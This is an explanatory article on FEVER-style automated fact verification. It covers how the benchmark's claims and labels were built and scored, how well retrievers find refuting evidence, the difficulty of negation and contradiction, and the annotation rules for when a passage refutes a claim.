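# FEVER-style fact verification: what it assumes about claims, trusted sources and named entities

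## What does a FEVER-style benchmark ask a system to do?

In automated fact verification, a program takes a written statement, searches a collection of documents for evidence about it, and decides whether the evidence supports it. Much of the research since 2018 is based on one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) presented 185,445 short claims that annotators had written and then checked against Wikipedia. Researchers use the dataset as a benchmark, a common test with known answers for comparing their systems.

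The test gives a system a claim (a short declarative statement) with no speaker, date or surrounding text. The system may search a trusted corpus, which is a fixed collection of documents that the benchmark treats as reliable. In FEVER, the corpus is a snapshot of Wikipedia from June 2017, with more than five million articles. The system must then return one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two, it must also return the sentences that justify the verdict.

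That last requirement was hard to impose with earlier datasets. A 2014 dataset had only 106 claims, taken from fact-checking websites. A 2017 dataset had 12,800 claims from PolitiFact, but it didn't include the journalists' reasons in a form programs could use, so systems judged each claim by its wording and details about the speaker.

### One claim, three steps

FEVER includes the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the ..." Checking it requires two Wikipedia pages.

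The first step is document retrieval. A component called the retriever ranks the documents in the corpus by their relevance to the claim and passes on the top few. The first FEVER system passed on five and measured relevance with TF-IDF, an old and simple weighting scheme. TF-IDF turns each page into a long list of numbers that stand for its words and pairs of adjacent words. A number is large if the word or pair is frequent on that page and rare in the rest of the corpus, so "Rodney" gets a much larger weight than "the". The retriever turns the claim into the same kind of list, treats the lists as vectors, and picks the pages most similar to the claim, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. For this claim, it must find the pages on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and Los Angeles County, although the claim mentions neither Los Angeles nor 1992.

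The next step is sentence selection. The first system used TF-IDF again to compare the claim with each sentence on its five pages, and kept the five closest sentences. Settling this claim requires two sentences together. One, from the page on the riots, gives "the Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County. The other identifies Los Angeles County as the most populous county in the country.

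The verdict is a judgement of textual entailment. A text entails a statement if someone who read the text and believed it would conclude that the statement is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof because it relies on common sense about what words mean and how the world works. Researchers call the text the premise and the statement the hypothesis. The premise may also contradict the hypothesis, so that the reader would conclude the hypothesis is false, or it may leave the question open. A FEVER system typically joins its selected sentences into a premise, takes the claim as the hypothesis, and has a trained classifier choose between entailment, contradiction and neither, which correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information. The two Los Angeles sentences together entail the claim, so the right verdict is supported.

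Entailment was already well studied in 2018 and had large datasets, but those datasets supply the premise with the question. A FEVER system has to find its premise among millions of pages, and the third step cannot use evidence that the first two miss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) credits FEVER with establishing the field's standard pipeline.

Most of the claims are easier than the one about the riots. Only 16.82% require combining two or more sentences, and 12.15% require sentences from more than one page.

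### Where the claims come from

FEVER's claims are artificial. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *FEVEROUS* that finding and marking the evidence for each real claim can be prohibitively expensive, and that using artificial claims is a way around this.

Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular pages, made up of 5,000 from a list of the most visited and the pages they link to. An annotator saw one random sentence at a time and wrote claims from it, each containing a single fact about the page's subject. The guidelines called for the subject's name instead of a pronoun and ruled out hedges such as "might be". The claims averaged 9.4 tokens (roughly, words).

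A claim that only reworded its source sentence would be trivial to verify, but one that drew freely on the annotator's own knowledge might have no evidence in Wikipedia. As a compromise, annotators also received a "dictionary" containing the first sentence of each page linked from the source sentence, and they could use that information in their claims. For instance, a sentence listing India's neighbours came with the first sentence of the page on China, which in 2017 still described China as the world's most populous country. An annotator could combine the two to write that India has a land border with the world's most populous country. To check this claim, a system has to start from the claim and connect the same two facts.

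Annotators then altered the claims in six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call mutations. The annotation guidelines illustrate all six with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK."

| Mutation | Example | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Same meaning |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | The two cannot both be true |
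| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Another country; neither claim settles the other |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | A political event in place of a country; neither claim settles the other |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Implies the original |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Follows from the original |

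The type of mutation does not determine the verdict. Swapping one country for another can produce a true claim as easily as a false one, and making a claim more specific may add details that the corpus does not cover. Annotators therefore labelled every claim, altered or not, in a separate round. Negation caused the most trouble because most annotators in trials did little more than insert "not", and Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this.

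All of these claims were derived from the same encyclopedia that later serves as evidence, which is why Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) call them "synthetic" in *Fact or Fiction*. This makes the task easier for a system, because the corpus usually contains the sentence a claim was based on, and the two often share several words.

### Three labels, none of them "true"

The annotator who labelled a claim knew which page it came from but not which sentence. The screen showed the introductory section of that page and of the pages it linked to, and the annotator could add any other Wikipedia page by its URL. Thorne and colleagues advised against spending more than two to three minutes on a claim. Annotators were to decide whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave them stronger reason to believe the claim was true or that it was false. They could use common sense but not their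 own knowledge of the subject. If nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, because it was too general or too specific, they labelled it "not enough information".

FEVER deliberately avoids the labels "true" and "false" because Thorne and colleagues did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They also expected systems developed on FEVER to work with other collections of text. A verdict therefore describes a claim's relation to a particular corpus. Claim writers were told that some of the source sentences might be inaccurate and that checking them was not their job. Under the benchmark's rules, a claim that accurately repeats a mistake in Wikipedia counts as supported.

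### How good are the annotations?

To measure consistency, Thorne and colleagues had five people label each of 7,506 claims, about 4% of the total, and computed Fleiss' kappa. This statistic discounts the agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The FEVER annotators reached 0.6841. An earlier entailment dataset had a kappa of 0.7, but its annotators did not have to find the premise themselves, so the FEVER figure looks respectable for a harder task.

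FEVER's labels are more reliable than its evidence, which is often incomplete. For 1% of the data, expert "super-annotators" searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could support or refute each claim. Measured against their lists, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, meaning that nearly all the sentences they chose were good evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of the good sentences. Many of these omissions don't affect the verdict. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, a super-annotator added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films, when one would have been enough. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% correct. Most of the errors were correct labels with insufficient evidence, and only four examples had the wrong label.

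Missing a sentence of evidence matters much more when it is the only one, because the claim is then labelled "not enough information" even though Wikipedia could settle it. After a public competition on FEVER in 2018, volunteers rechecked 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 87 of them were labelled "not enough information" but should have been labelled supported or refuted. The label therefore sometimes means only that an annotator stopped looking before finding the evidence. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so the rate of such errors in the whole dataset is probably a good deal lower.

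### The FEVER score

A system's FEVER score is the share of claims for which it gives the right verdict and returns at least one complete set of annotated evidence. Claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information" need no evidence. A set is a minimal group of sentences that settles the claim, and some claims have several sets. The set for the Rodney King claim has two sentences, so a system that answers "supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots gets no credit. The scorer considers at most five sentences per claim (DeHaven and Scott, 2023, *BEVERS*), so a system cannot improve its chances by submitting whole pages.

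The first system had a FEVER score of 31.87%. Without the evidence requirement, it gave the right verdict on 50.91% of claims. The 19-point difference comes from claims on which its verdict was right but the sentences it returned did not match a complete annotated set of evidence.

Retrieval was the main source of error. The system selected a complete set of evidence for only 45.89% of the claims that needed it. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of its failures by hand and found that it had retrieved no correct evidence in 58.27% of them, while the entailment step had misjudged suitable evidence in 13.84%. Gaps in the annotation also lowered its score, since in 21.85% of these cases the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed. When the researchers supplied the annotated sentences directly, the same entailment classifier was right for 80.82% of claims in the development set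 (a portion of the data for tuning systems).

Claims labelled "not enough information" come without evidence sentences, so that classifier had no premises from which to learn the third verdict. Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes. One paired each such claim with a random sentence from Wikipedia, and the other used a sentence from the page that the retriever ranked closest to the claim. Random sentences produced the better classifier when the evidence was supplied, with 88.00% accuracy, but the worse complete system, with a FEVER score of 23.53% on the development set against 32.57%. Because random sentences are almost always off the subject, the classifier had learned to predict "not enough information" when the premise was about something else. A working retriever returns sentences that are on the subject but don't settle the claim, and the classifier mistook these for support or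 refutation.

The 31.87% is lower than the score a program would get by answering "not enough information" every time. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so that program would have a FEVER score of 33.33%. In the 2018 competition, 15 of the 23 teams scored higher than 33.33%.

### Scores since 2018, and FEVER's descendants

The competition used a separate, larger test set, on which the first system scored 27.45% and the winning entry 64.21%. The winner kept the three steps but changed how each was done. It matched keywords in the claim to page titles, used page views to rank the candidates, and used neural networks for both sentence selection and the verdict. Scores then rose more slowly. DeHaven and Scott list 69.66% for a system from 2020 and 76.80% for one from 2021, and their own system, BEVERS, reached 77.70% in 2023, the highest score up to then.

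BEVERS is also a three-step pipeline, but it is carefully tuned and uses larger pretrained language models. After a first search, it follows the hyperlinks in the sentences it has found and searches the linked pages too, as the Rodney King claim requires. Its verdicts were right 80.24% of the time, whether or not it found the right evidence. That is two and a half points above its FEVER score, compared with a gap of 21 points for the first system on the same test. By 2023, a good system that got the verdict right had nearly always found the annotated sentences too.

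Other researchers kept the design and changed the claims or the corpus:

- Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, wrote 26,171 claims that need evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles. Their best pipeline found all the evidence and the right verdict for 14.9% of claims, against 81% for people.
- FEVEROUS, by Aly and colleagues, has 87,026 longer claims whose evidence may lie in table cells as well as sentences, anywhere in an article. The first system got both evidence and verdict right for 18%.
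- SciFact, by Wadden and colleagues, checks 1,409 expert-written claims against 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers. Its claims derive from sentences in which one paper cites another, and each label applies to a pair of claim and abstract.

The organisers of the original competition have moved on to other kinds of claims. The FEVER workshop (2025) ran its contest on real-world claims, and *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) covers claims that combine images and text.

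FEVER is still used, often only in part. People who build retrievers use just the first step. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 retrievers with 6,666 FEVER claims as search queries over 5.4 million documents. The study used nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results and has a maximum of 1. BM25, a keyword formula related to TF-IDF, scored 0.651, and the best neural retriever, GTE large v1.5, scored 0.939. A version of FEVER with deliberately confusing distractors is also among the ten retrieval tests in *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026), where Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores 87.3 out of 100. Neural retrievers' scores may be inflated, because FEVER may have been in their training data.

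Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, avoided that problem by choosing a retriever whose supervised training did not include FEVER. They used the dataset to study language models as judges of evidence, as did *R2VC* (2026). In one experiment, ten models, all small enough to install locally, read the same passages for 100 FEVER claims and gave the right verdict for between 72% and 85% of them. These figures are not directly comparable with the FEVER scores above because the models did not have to return evidence.

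In another experiment, a nine-billion-parameter model checked the same 100 claims against two stores of text. It got 81 right with a store of just 46 passages, all annotated evidence for some claim in the sample, and 62 right with the full Wikipedia snapshot. (A repeat of the Wikipedia run gave 66, so differences of a few points mean little.) Almost all of the loss came from the 34 claims labelled "not enough information", where the model went from 24 right to 6. On the 66 claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, it got 57 right with the small store and 56 with the full snapshot. The small store often had nothing on the subject of a "not enough information" claim, and the model correctly chose that label. The full snapshot has pages on the subject, and when it gave the model relevant sentences that didn't settle the claim, the model mostly labelled the claim supported or refuted, much as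 the classifier trained on random sentences had done eight years earlier.

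## Why should a claim's wording be enough to find the evidence against it?

A FEVER claim comes without a speaker, date or context, so any search for evidence has to start from the claim's own words. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, point out that FEVER, HoVer, SciFact and FEVEROUS all assume that a claim's content is enough to find evidence against it in a trusted corpus. They call this the global counter-evidence assumption.

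It can be put more exactly. Let R(c) be the passages that a system retrieves from its corpus for a claim c. The system has grounds to refute c only if

R(c) contains a set of passages E such that E and c cannot both be true.

E may be one sentence or several. For a system to refute false claims reliably, and only false ones, five conditions have to hold:

1. The system can work out which people, places and things the names in c refer to.
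2. E exists in the corpus.
3. A query built from c reaches E.
4. The system can recognise that E is incompatible with c.
5. The corpus is true and consistent.

The first condition can fail when different entities share a name. The second fails for many real-world false claims because nobody has published anything that contradicts them. But a search can also miss the evidence when the names are clear and the evidence is in the corpus.

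### How FEVER's design helps the search

The mutations that produced FEVER's false claims usually changed only one part of a sentence. Glockner and colleagues give the example "Telemundo is an English-language television network," which would be true if "English" were replaced with "Spanish." The remaining words still describe the right page, so a search with them should find it.

Claims also could not use pronouns. They had to name their subject, with only minor variations ("River Amazon" for "Amazon River"), so the claim itself very often contains the title of a useful page.

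Thorne and colleagues warned that refuting a claim can be harder than answering a question. A question normally contains the information a search engine needs to find its answer, while a false claim may leave out the information needed to find evidence against it. Their example is "Fiji's largest island is Kauai," which a system can refute with the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island." The claim doesn't mention Hawaii, but a search can still succeed because Kauai, the wrong answer, has its own page. If the false part of a claim is vaguer, the search has less information to use.

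### Retrieval by words, by meaning and in several steps

BM25, the usual successor to TF-IDF, also rewards a passage for containing the claim's rarer words, but with two corrections. In a common form, the score of a passage d for a claim c is a sum over the words t in the claim:

score(c, d) = Σ idf(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here idf(t) is large for words that are rare in the corpus, f is the number of times t occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often set near 0.9 and 0.4. With those values, in a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 1 × idf, two contribute 1.31 × idf and ten contribute 1.74 × idf, so further repetition soon adds little. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages somewhat, since they contain more words of every kind.

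Neither formula connects "physician" with "doctor", but dense retrieval tries to. A neural network, trained on examples to place related texts close together, turns the claim and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The retriever then returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the claim's. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes handling such gaps in wording as a large part of the method's appeal, but also finds that dense retrievers favour short documents, early mentions and literal matches, and that these biases can push factual evidence down the ranking. As Velev's scores showed, dense retrieval does much better than BM25 on FEVER claims.

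Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the lists, often with reciprocal-rank fusion, which gives a passage 1 / (60 + its rank) from each list and adds the two scores. A passage that comes fifth in both lists (0.031) beats one that comes first in one list and thirtieth in the other (0.028). Many systems then apply a cross-encoder, a model that processes the claim and a passage together. Cross-encoders are usually more accurate than comparing embeddings but far too slow for millions of passages, so they only reorder the top few dozen.

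All of these methods look for passages that resemble the claim, but the decisive passage may not resemble it. Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France." In their version, three passages establish that the claim is true: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. If Alder were in Belgium instead, the claim would be false.

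| Passage | Content words it shares with the claim |
|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme. | Acme, and "founder" if the search engine ignores word endings |
| Mira was born in Alder. | born |
| Alder is a city in Belgium. | none |

When the claim was true, the last passage shared the word "France" with it. Making the claim false removed that link, so BM25 gives the passage a score of zero. A dense retriever does little better, because nothing in the claim points to Alder or Belgium. A corpus the size of Wikipedia also has many sentences about founders and French birthplaces that are closer to the claim. "Mira was born in Alder" is hard to find too, since the only word it shares with the claim appears in nearly every biography.

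A system can solve this problem by searching more than once. It first searches with the claim and finds that Mira founded Acme. It then searches for Mira's birthplace, finds Alder, and searches for the country Alder is in. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a controller that plans such a chain in advance and requires a language model to quote a source for each answer before the answer goes into the next query. Another design gives the model what the system has found so far and prompts it to identify the missing fact. In both designs, each step needs the result of the one before. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, a chain of three would succeed 73% of the time.

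Evidence spread over several sentences is common, even within a single article. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) took statements from the introductions of Wikipedia biographies and used retrievers to search for the supporting sentences further down the same page. The top five results from ColBERTv2, the best of three first-stage retrievers, contained 88.9% of the evidence when one sentence was enough, 68.4% when the evidence consisted of two sentences, and 46.8% when it consisted of three. The articles mostly support these statements, and each search covered only one page. A reranker that generates written reasoning about each candidate raised BM25's share in the top five from 56.0% to 63.3%, but it could only reorder BM25's first ten results, which contained 66.0% of the evidence.

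### What missed evidence costs

Retrieval puts a limit on everything after it, and for FEVER the limit is easy to calculate. Call a claim covered if the retrieved text includes a complete set of annotated evidence for it. Suppose that a perfect judge makes the final decision. It gets every covered claim right, gets every uncovered supported or refuted claim wrong, and always recognises a claim whose correct label is "not enough information". Each label accounts for a third of the development set, so

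highest possible score = (2 × coverage + 1) / 3

With five documents per claim, the first system covered 55.30% of the claims that need evidence. The limit is (2 × 0.553 + 1) / 3, or 70.2%. Thorne and colleagues report how it changes with the number of documents:

| Documents retrieved | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | 25.31% | 55.30% | 65.86% | 75.92% | 86.59% |
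| Highest possible score | 50.21% | 70.20% | 77.24% | 83.95% | 91.06% |

Choosing five sentences from those five documents loses more evidence, which lowers coverage to 44.22% and the limit to 62.81%. The complete system scored 32.57% on the same claims. Of the 67 points it fell short of a perfect score, about 37 were lost in retrieval, before classification.

Thorne and colleagues tried passing whole pages to their classifier, which keeps the evidence that sentence selection throws away. The share of correct verdicts (ignoring evidence) dropped from 52.09% to 41.57%, as the classifier performed poorly on long premises. A wider search can therefore lower the score even though it raises the highest score possible.

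The limit applies to the FEVER score, which requires evidence. A system's plain accuracy can exceed the limit if the system guesses correctly or uses good evidence that the annotators missed. Newer retrievers have raised the limit a good deal. When Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia with a hybrid method, the judge received complete evidence for 54 of 66 FEVER claims, which would put the limit for their sample of 100 at 88%.

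### Is evidence against a claim harder to find than evidence for it?

The coverage figures above combine true and false claims. In *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*, Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021) counted them separately on FEVER's development set, which has equal numbers of each. Their document search found none of the annotated evidence for 147 false claims and 82 true ones. They then added the correct documents to the results, so that only sentence selection could fail. Sentence selection missed the evidence for 330 false claims and 205 true ones.

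They blame names that are unrelated to the evidence. The claim "Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows" is false because Galecki appeared in *Roseanne* on ABC and *The Big Bang Theory* on CBS. The sentence selector returned five sentences, four of them about NBC programmes and none from Galecki's page. FEVER's editing naturally produces such claims, because replacing one name with another tends to put two unrelated things in the same sentence. Dong and colleagues looked up the names in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Among claims with at least two names they could find there, the names had no direct relation in 77% of the false claims and 58% of the true ones.

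To test the explanation, they took true claims and replaced the second name with another of the same kind. The share of evidence found in the top five sentences fell from 91.9% on the original claims to 68.8% on 1,102 altered ones. (The alterations were automatic and some produced nonsense. Of 100 that the researchers checked, 73 were clearly false.)

Training separate models to find supporting and refuting sentences, then merging their results, cut misses from 330 to 241 on the original false claims and from 205 to 112 on true claims. But the full system's FEVER score rose by less than half a point on the official test set, where the document search could also fail. Dong and colleagues suspect that the document search, which had not been improved, was failing to find the pages that the better sentence selector needed.

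On FEVER, a false claim's wording makes the evidence against it only modestly harder to find. The selector found at least some of the evidence against most false claims, and newer retrievers have since outperformed its method.

### Why similarity cannot single out a contradiction

A more basic difficulty comes from ranking by similarity at all. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, illustrate it with three sentences:

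- The town had 1,200 residents in 2010.
- In 2010, the town's population was 1,200.
- The town had 1,400 residents in 2010.

If the first sentence is the claim, a retriever built to find contradictions should score the third sentence high and the second low. If it did this by placing contradictory sentences close together, the first and second sentences would both have to be close to the third, since both contradict it. But two points that are close to the same point are also close to each other, so the retriever would report the first two sentences as a contradiction even though they agree. A similarity score that shows which sentences are about the same thing can't also show which of them disagree.

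To measure the problem, Banerjee and Usbeck used real Wikipedia edits that reversed the verdict on a claim. They put the sentences from before and after each edit into one collection, then made a query from each sentence by translating it into German and back. For each query, the retriever had to rank the contradicting sentence above the original. Cosine similarity succeeded for 1.2% of 3,932 queries, and SparseCL, a 2025 method trained to find contradictions, succeeded for 12.1%.

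Their own method, MOLDCAST, reached 39.9%. It adds to the cosine a second score, built from learned values that are meant to differ when two texts conflict:

K(q, d) = (1/n) × Σ a(q) × a(d) × ‖v(q) − v(d)‖²

The sum runs over n learned "slots". In each slot, v is a short list of numbers representing the text's content, and a is a number between 0 and 1 for how relevant the text is to that slot. K is high when two texts are far apart. This avoids the problem above, because two sentences can both be far from a third and still be close to each other. The trained model mostly detects changed numbers, which account for 61% of the edits, and it ignores how large the change is. It treats 6 and 7 as just as contradictory as 6 and 90, so "about 1,200" would contradict "1,250".

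Banerjee and Usbeck found that scores on older tests of this kind look far better because GPT-4 wrote the contradictions in two of the three standard benchmarks in a recognisable style. When they replaced what MOLDCAST had learned about each query with an average over all queries, it still kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over plain cosine similarity.

Fact verification can still work despite the 1.2% result, because the contradicting sentence generally ranked only slightly below one that agreed with the query. A correct result in second place scores 0.63 on nDCG@10, and cosine similarity averaged 0.535 on this test, so the contradiction was typically among the first few results. A FEVER system passes on five sentences, so the contradiction doesn't have to rank first. The weakness matters when the corpus contains sentences that support the false claim as well as sentences that contradict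 it, but a consistent corpus has no supporting sentences to outrank the contradiction.

### Negation

Negation can reverse a sentence's meaning with little change in wording, and retrievers handle it poorly. NevIR, a benchmark from 2023, uses pairs of documents that are identical except for a negation, with one query that fits each document. A pair counts as correct only if the retriever ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time, but a retriever that overlooks the negation scores zero because it ranks the same document first both times. Most of the models in the original study scored 25% or lower.

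van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the study with newer models. The best were large language models that read a whole list of candidates and reorder it. These improved on earlier approaches by about 20%, but people still did better. Training on NevIR raised scores on NevIR, yet the improvement did not reliably carry over to ExcluIR, a test with queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Only a cross-encoder carried its gains between the two. The models that cope with negation are thus the ones that read the query and the document together, and they are too slow to search a whole corpus. They can only rescue passages that a cheaper retriever has already found.

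Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested the retrievers that need less compute on a larger scale. They had a language model edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one of its original claims, which produced about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Given a query on the general topic, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs where the edit changed less than 2% of the text. Two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, did so in 58% and 56% of these pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

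Abrishamchian and colleagues count this in BM25's favour because it separates the two versions better. For fact verification, the result is more ambiguous. The queries were neutral, so ranking the original higher isn't evidence that BM25 detects the negation; the edit may have removed words that matched the query. A dense retriever that gives a statement and its denial nearly equal scores will at least retrieve the denial, but the judge then has to tell them apart without help from the retriever.

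### When the corpus contains both sides

On contested questions, retrievers return more supporting than opposing documents. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected about 3,000 questions from surveys and debate sites, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. When the top five documents covered only one side, it was significantly more often the supporting side, for every retriever they analysed. When they used the opinions themselves as queries, the results shifted towards whichever view the query stated. They call this "retriever sycophancy", though matching words and meanings is enough to produce it. A shortage of opposing documents can't fully explain the lean towards support, because *Beyond Relevance* (2024) also found it in a collection built to be balanced between the two sides.

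A fact-checking system uses the claim as its query, so when a false claim has some support in the corpus, the system will tend to retrieve that support first. FEVER hardly tests this, because articles in a single encyclopedia rarely contradict each other, whereas medical papers often do. In the 2025 TREC BioGen competition, systems had to search PubMed, a database of some 30 million medical papers, for abstracts that supported or contradicted sentences from medical answers. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 23 entries found 19.4% of the contradicting abstracts, while one entry found 74.4% of the supporting ones. Human assessors examined eight entries and found that three had produced no valid contradictions.

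An experiment in the same paper suggests that retrieval alone does not explain that gap. Sahoo and colleagues developed their system on 188 SciFact claims and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct result is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second. With BM25 and a classifier, the score was 0.927 for supporting evidence and 0.109 for contradicting evidence. A revised version kept BM25 but used 1,000 candidates instead of 500, and discarded sentences without an explicit negation such as "no evidence of" before looking for contradictions. Its score for contradicting evidence was 0.750. SciFact has only 5,183 abstracts, so the original 500 candidates were already almost a tenth of the corpus and probably included most of the contradictions, which the classifier had failed to pick out. However, the filter would also discard "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island",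 which refutes the claim about Fiji without a negative word.

### Searching for the opposite

If a claim is a poor query for finding evidence against it, a system could search for something else. *CLASH* (2026), which looks for conflicting rules in collections of policy documents, has a language model write a sentence that contradicts each rule and uses it to reorder the search results. For a rule that forbids leave in an employee's last two weeks, the model writes one that permits it. Changing the weight given to the invented sentence from 0.25 to 0.75 altered the number of known conflicts in the top 25 results by at most one. Sahoo and colleagues tried a cruder version with 25 negative rewordings of each query, such as "no effect of". Its score for contradicting evidence was 0.023, the worst of their five systems. They think the formula that ranked the results was probably at fault.

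Negating a claim adds few new words to search with. "Fiji's largest island is not Kauai" is no better as a query than "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." A useful rewrite would name Viti Levu, the actual largest island, but the model must already have the right answer to write it.

Dense retrievers may already use more than a query's wording. They are built on language models, which absorb many facts in training, and Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that these facts affect the ranking. They gave eight retrievers pairs of passages that differed only in their answer to the query. The more strongly the underlying model favoured the usual answer over the alternative, the larger the advantage of the passage that contained it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.30, when the passage with the usual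 answer was about a different relation and did not answer the query.

For a false claim about a well-known fact, this bias could help retrieve the passage with the correct answer even though the claim names a wrong one. It would hurt retrieval where the corpus is more recent than the model or the correct answer is obscure. Avigad and colleagues did not test queries that contain a wrong answer, as false claims do, so their experiments don't establish how strong the bias would be against a name already in the query.

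## When does a retrieved passage refute a claim?

Even the right passage can leave the verdict open, because a passage rarely states that a particular claim is false. For example, Wikipedia gives Mozart's birthplace as Salzburg but does not list the cities where he was not born. The Salzburg sentence refutes "Mozart was born in Vienna" only if we add the unstated premise that nobody is born in two cities.

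Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It’s a Contradiction—No, it’s Not*, put this formally. Let T be the passage, H the claim and K the reader's background knowledge. T and H are often consistent when taken alone, and conflict only once K comes in:

K and T together entail that H is false.

"Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna" only if "Mozart" means the same person in both sentences, a person can have only one birthplace, and Salzburg and Vienna don't overlap. "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" have the same grammar, but they don't conflict, because a person can visit many cities.

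A relation is single-valued, or functional, if each entity can have at most one value for it, as with birthplace and date of death. A person can have several occupations, citizenships or film roles, so evidence of one does little to confirm or rule out another.

Even for single-valued relations, two different values are usually compatible. Ritter and colleagues extracted statements from 117 million web pages, picked the 20 common relations that their program rated most likely to be single-valued, and looked for subjects with more than one value. They checked 8,844 pairs of apparently conflicting statements by hand and found 110 genuine contradictions, or 1.2%. Mozart, for example, was listed as born in both Salzburg and Austria, and as dying of both renal failure and kidney disease. Birth years of 1883 and 1997 for John Smith belonged to two different people. A quarter of the 20 relations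 were not single-valued, which added to the false alarms. At its best balance of precision and recall, their detector found 29% of the genuine contradictions, and 48% of the pairs it flagged were genuine. Ambiguous names caused about half of its false alarms, and another third arose because it lacked the information that one place was inside another.

Refutation is easier to judge in FEVER because annotators altered many of its claims to make them false. But they still had to decide, for each claim, which facts rule out which others.

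### FEVER's rulings

The general test for FEVER's annotators was whether the selected sentences gave them stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. That left many cases open, and the annotators added specific rulings to the guidelines after consulting the organisers. These are the main ones on exclusion, from the guidelines and paper by Thorne and colleagues:

| Claim | Evidence | Ruling | Reason |
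|---|---|---|---|
| Shakira is Canadian. | She is a Colombian singer. | Not enough information | A person can have two citizenships. |
| Someone was a lawyer. | The article introduces them as an actor. | Not enough information | A list of jobs may leave some out. |
| Someone was in a film. | A list of their films omits it. | Not enough information | A list of films may leave some out. |
| Someone was in a film. | They were born after its release. | Refuted | The dates rule it out. |
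| Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013. | He had already died. | Refuted | The claim names a time. |

Under the guidelines, the only other way to refute a claim that someone had a role in a film is with evidence that their acting debut came at least a few years after it. Tense doesn't matter unless the claim names a time, so a sentence stating that Frank Sinatra "was an American singer" supports the claim that he is a musician. A claimed number of awards counts as a minimum, so evidence that someone won five Academy Awards doesn't refute a claim that they won three.

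Some claims rule out certain facts, and a passage that states one of those facts refutes them. Any award would refute "Schindler's List received no awards", and the guidelines cite the film's seven Academy Awards. Similarly, one role on another network would refute the claim that Johnny Galecki acted only in NBC shows. A reader needs very little background knowledge to see these conflicts.

In other cases the missing premise is in the corpus. To check "Colin Firth is a Gemini," an annotator combines the sentence giving his date of birth, 10 September, with a sentence from the page on Gemini that gives the sign's dates as 21 May to 21 June. Together the two sentences refute the claim, and the annotator doesn't need to know any astrology.

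Under these rulings, replacing one name with another, as FEVER's annotators often did, does not reliably produce a claim that a system can refute. If the relation allows only one value, the original fact rules out the new claim. Otherwise, the original fact neither supports nor refutes it, just as a trip to the UK does not show whether someone also went to France. Refuted is the rarest label in the training data, with 29,775 claims, compared with 35,639 labelled "not enough information" and 80,035 labelled supported. The strict rulings probably contribute to this, though annotators also began by writing true claims.

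Not every example in the guidelines fits the rulings. One example refutes "Water occurs artificially" with a sentence that begins "It also occurs in nature". Natural and artificial are opposites, but water can occur both ways, just as a person can be both an actor and a lawyer. "Telemundo is an English-language television network" is a less clear case. According to Glockner and colleagues, the evidence against it is that Telemundo is Spanish, which refutes the claim only if a network has a single language. Most networks do, but some are bilingual.

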